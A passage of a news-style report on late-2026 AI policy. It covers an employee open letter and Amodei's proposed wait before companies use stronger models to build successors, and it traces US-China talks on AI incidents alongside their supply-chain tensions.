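Pressure for a slowdown has grown inside the industry. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. In November Amodei proposed US legislation that included a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company used a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause, and the wait he proposes is far shorter than the halt that Scher and his colleagues want. David Sacks, an adviser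 to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios.

The United States and China have also started to talk about AI. Axios reported that after a summit in September 2026, the American side announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. An incident channel is close to the exchange of information that Barnett recommends as a first step, but it falls far short of letting Chinese inspectors into an American data centre.

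China and the United States still use their supply-chain chokepoints against each other. Ten days after China extended its rare-earth truce by only two months, the United States restricted Chinese companies' access to chips abroad.
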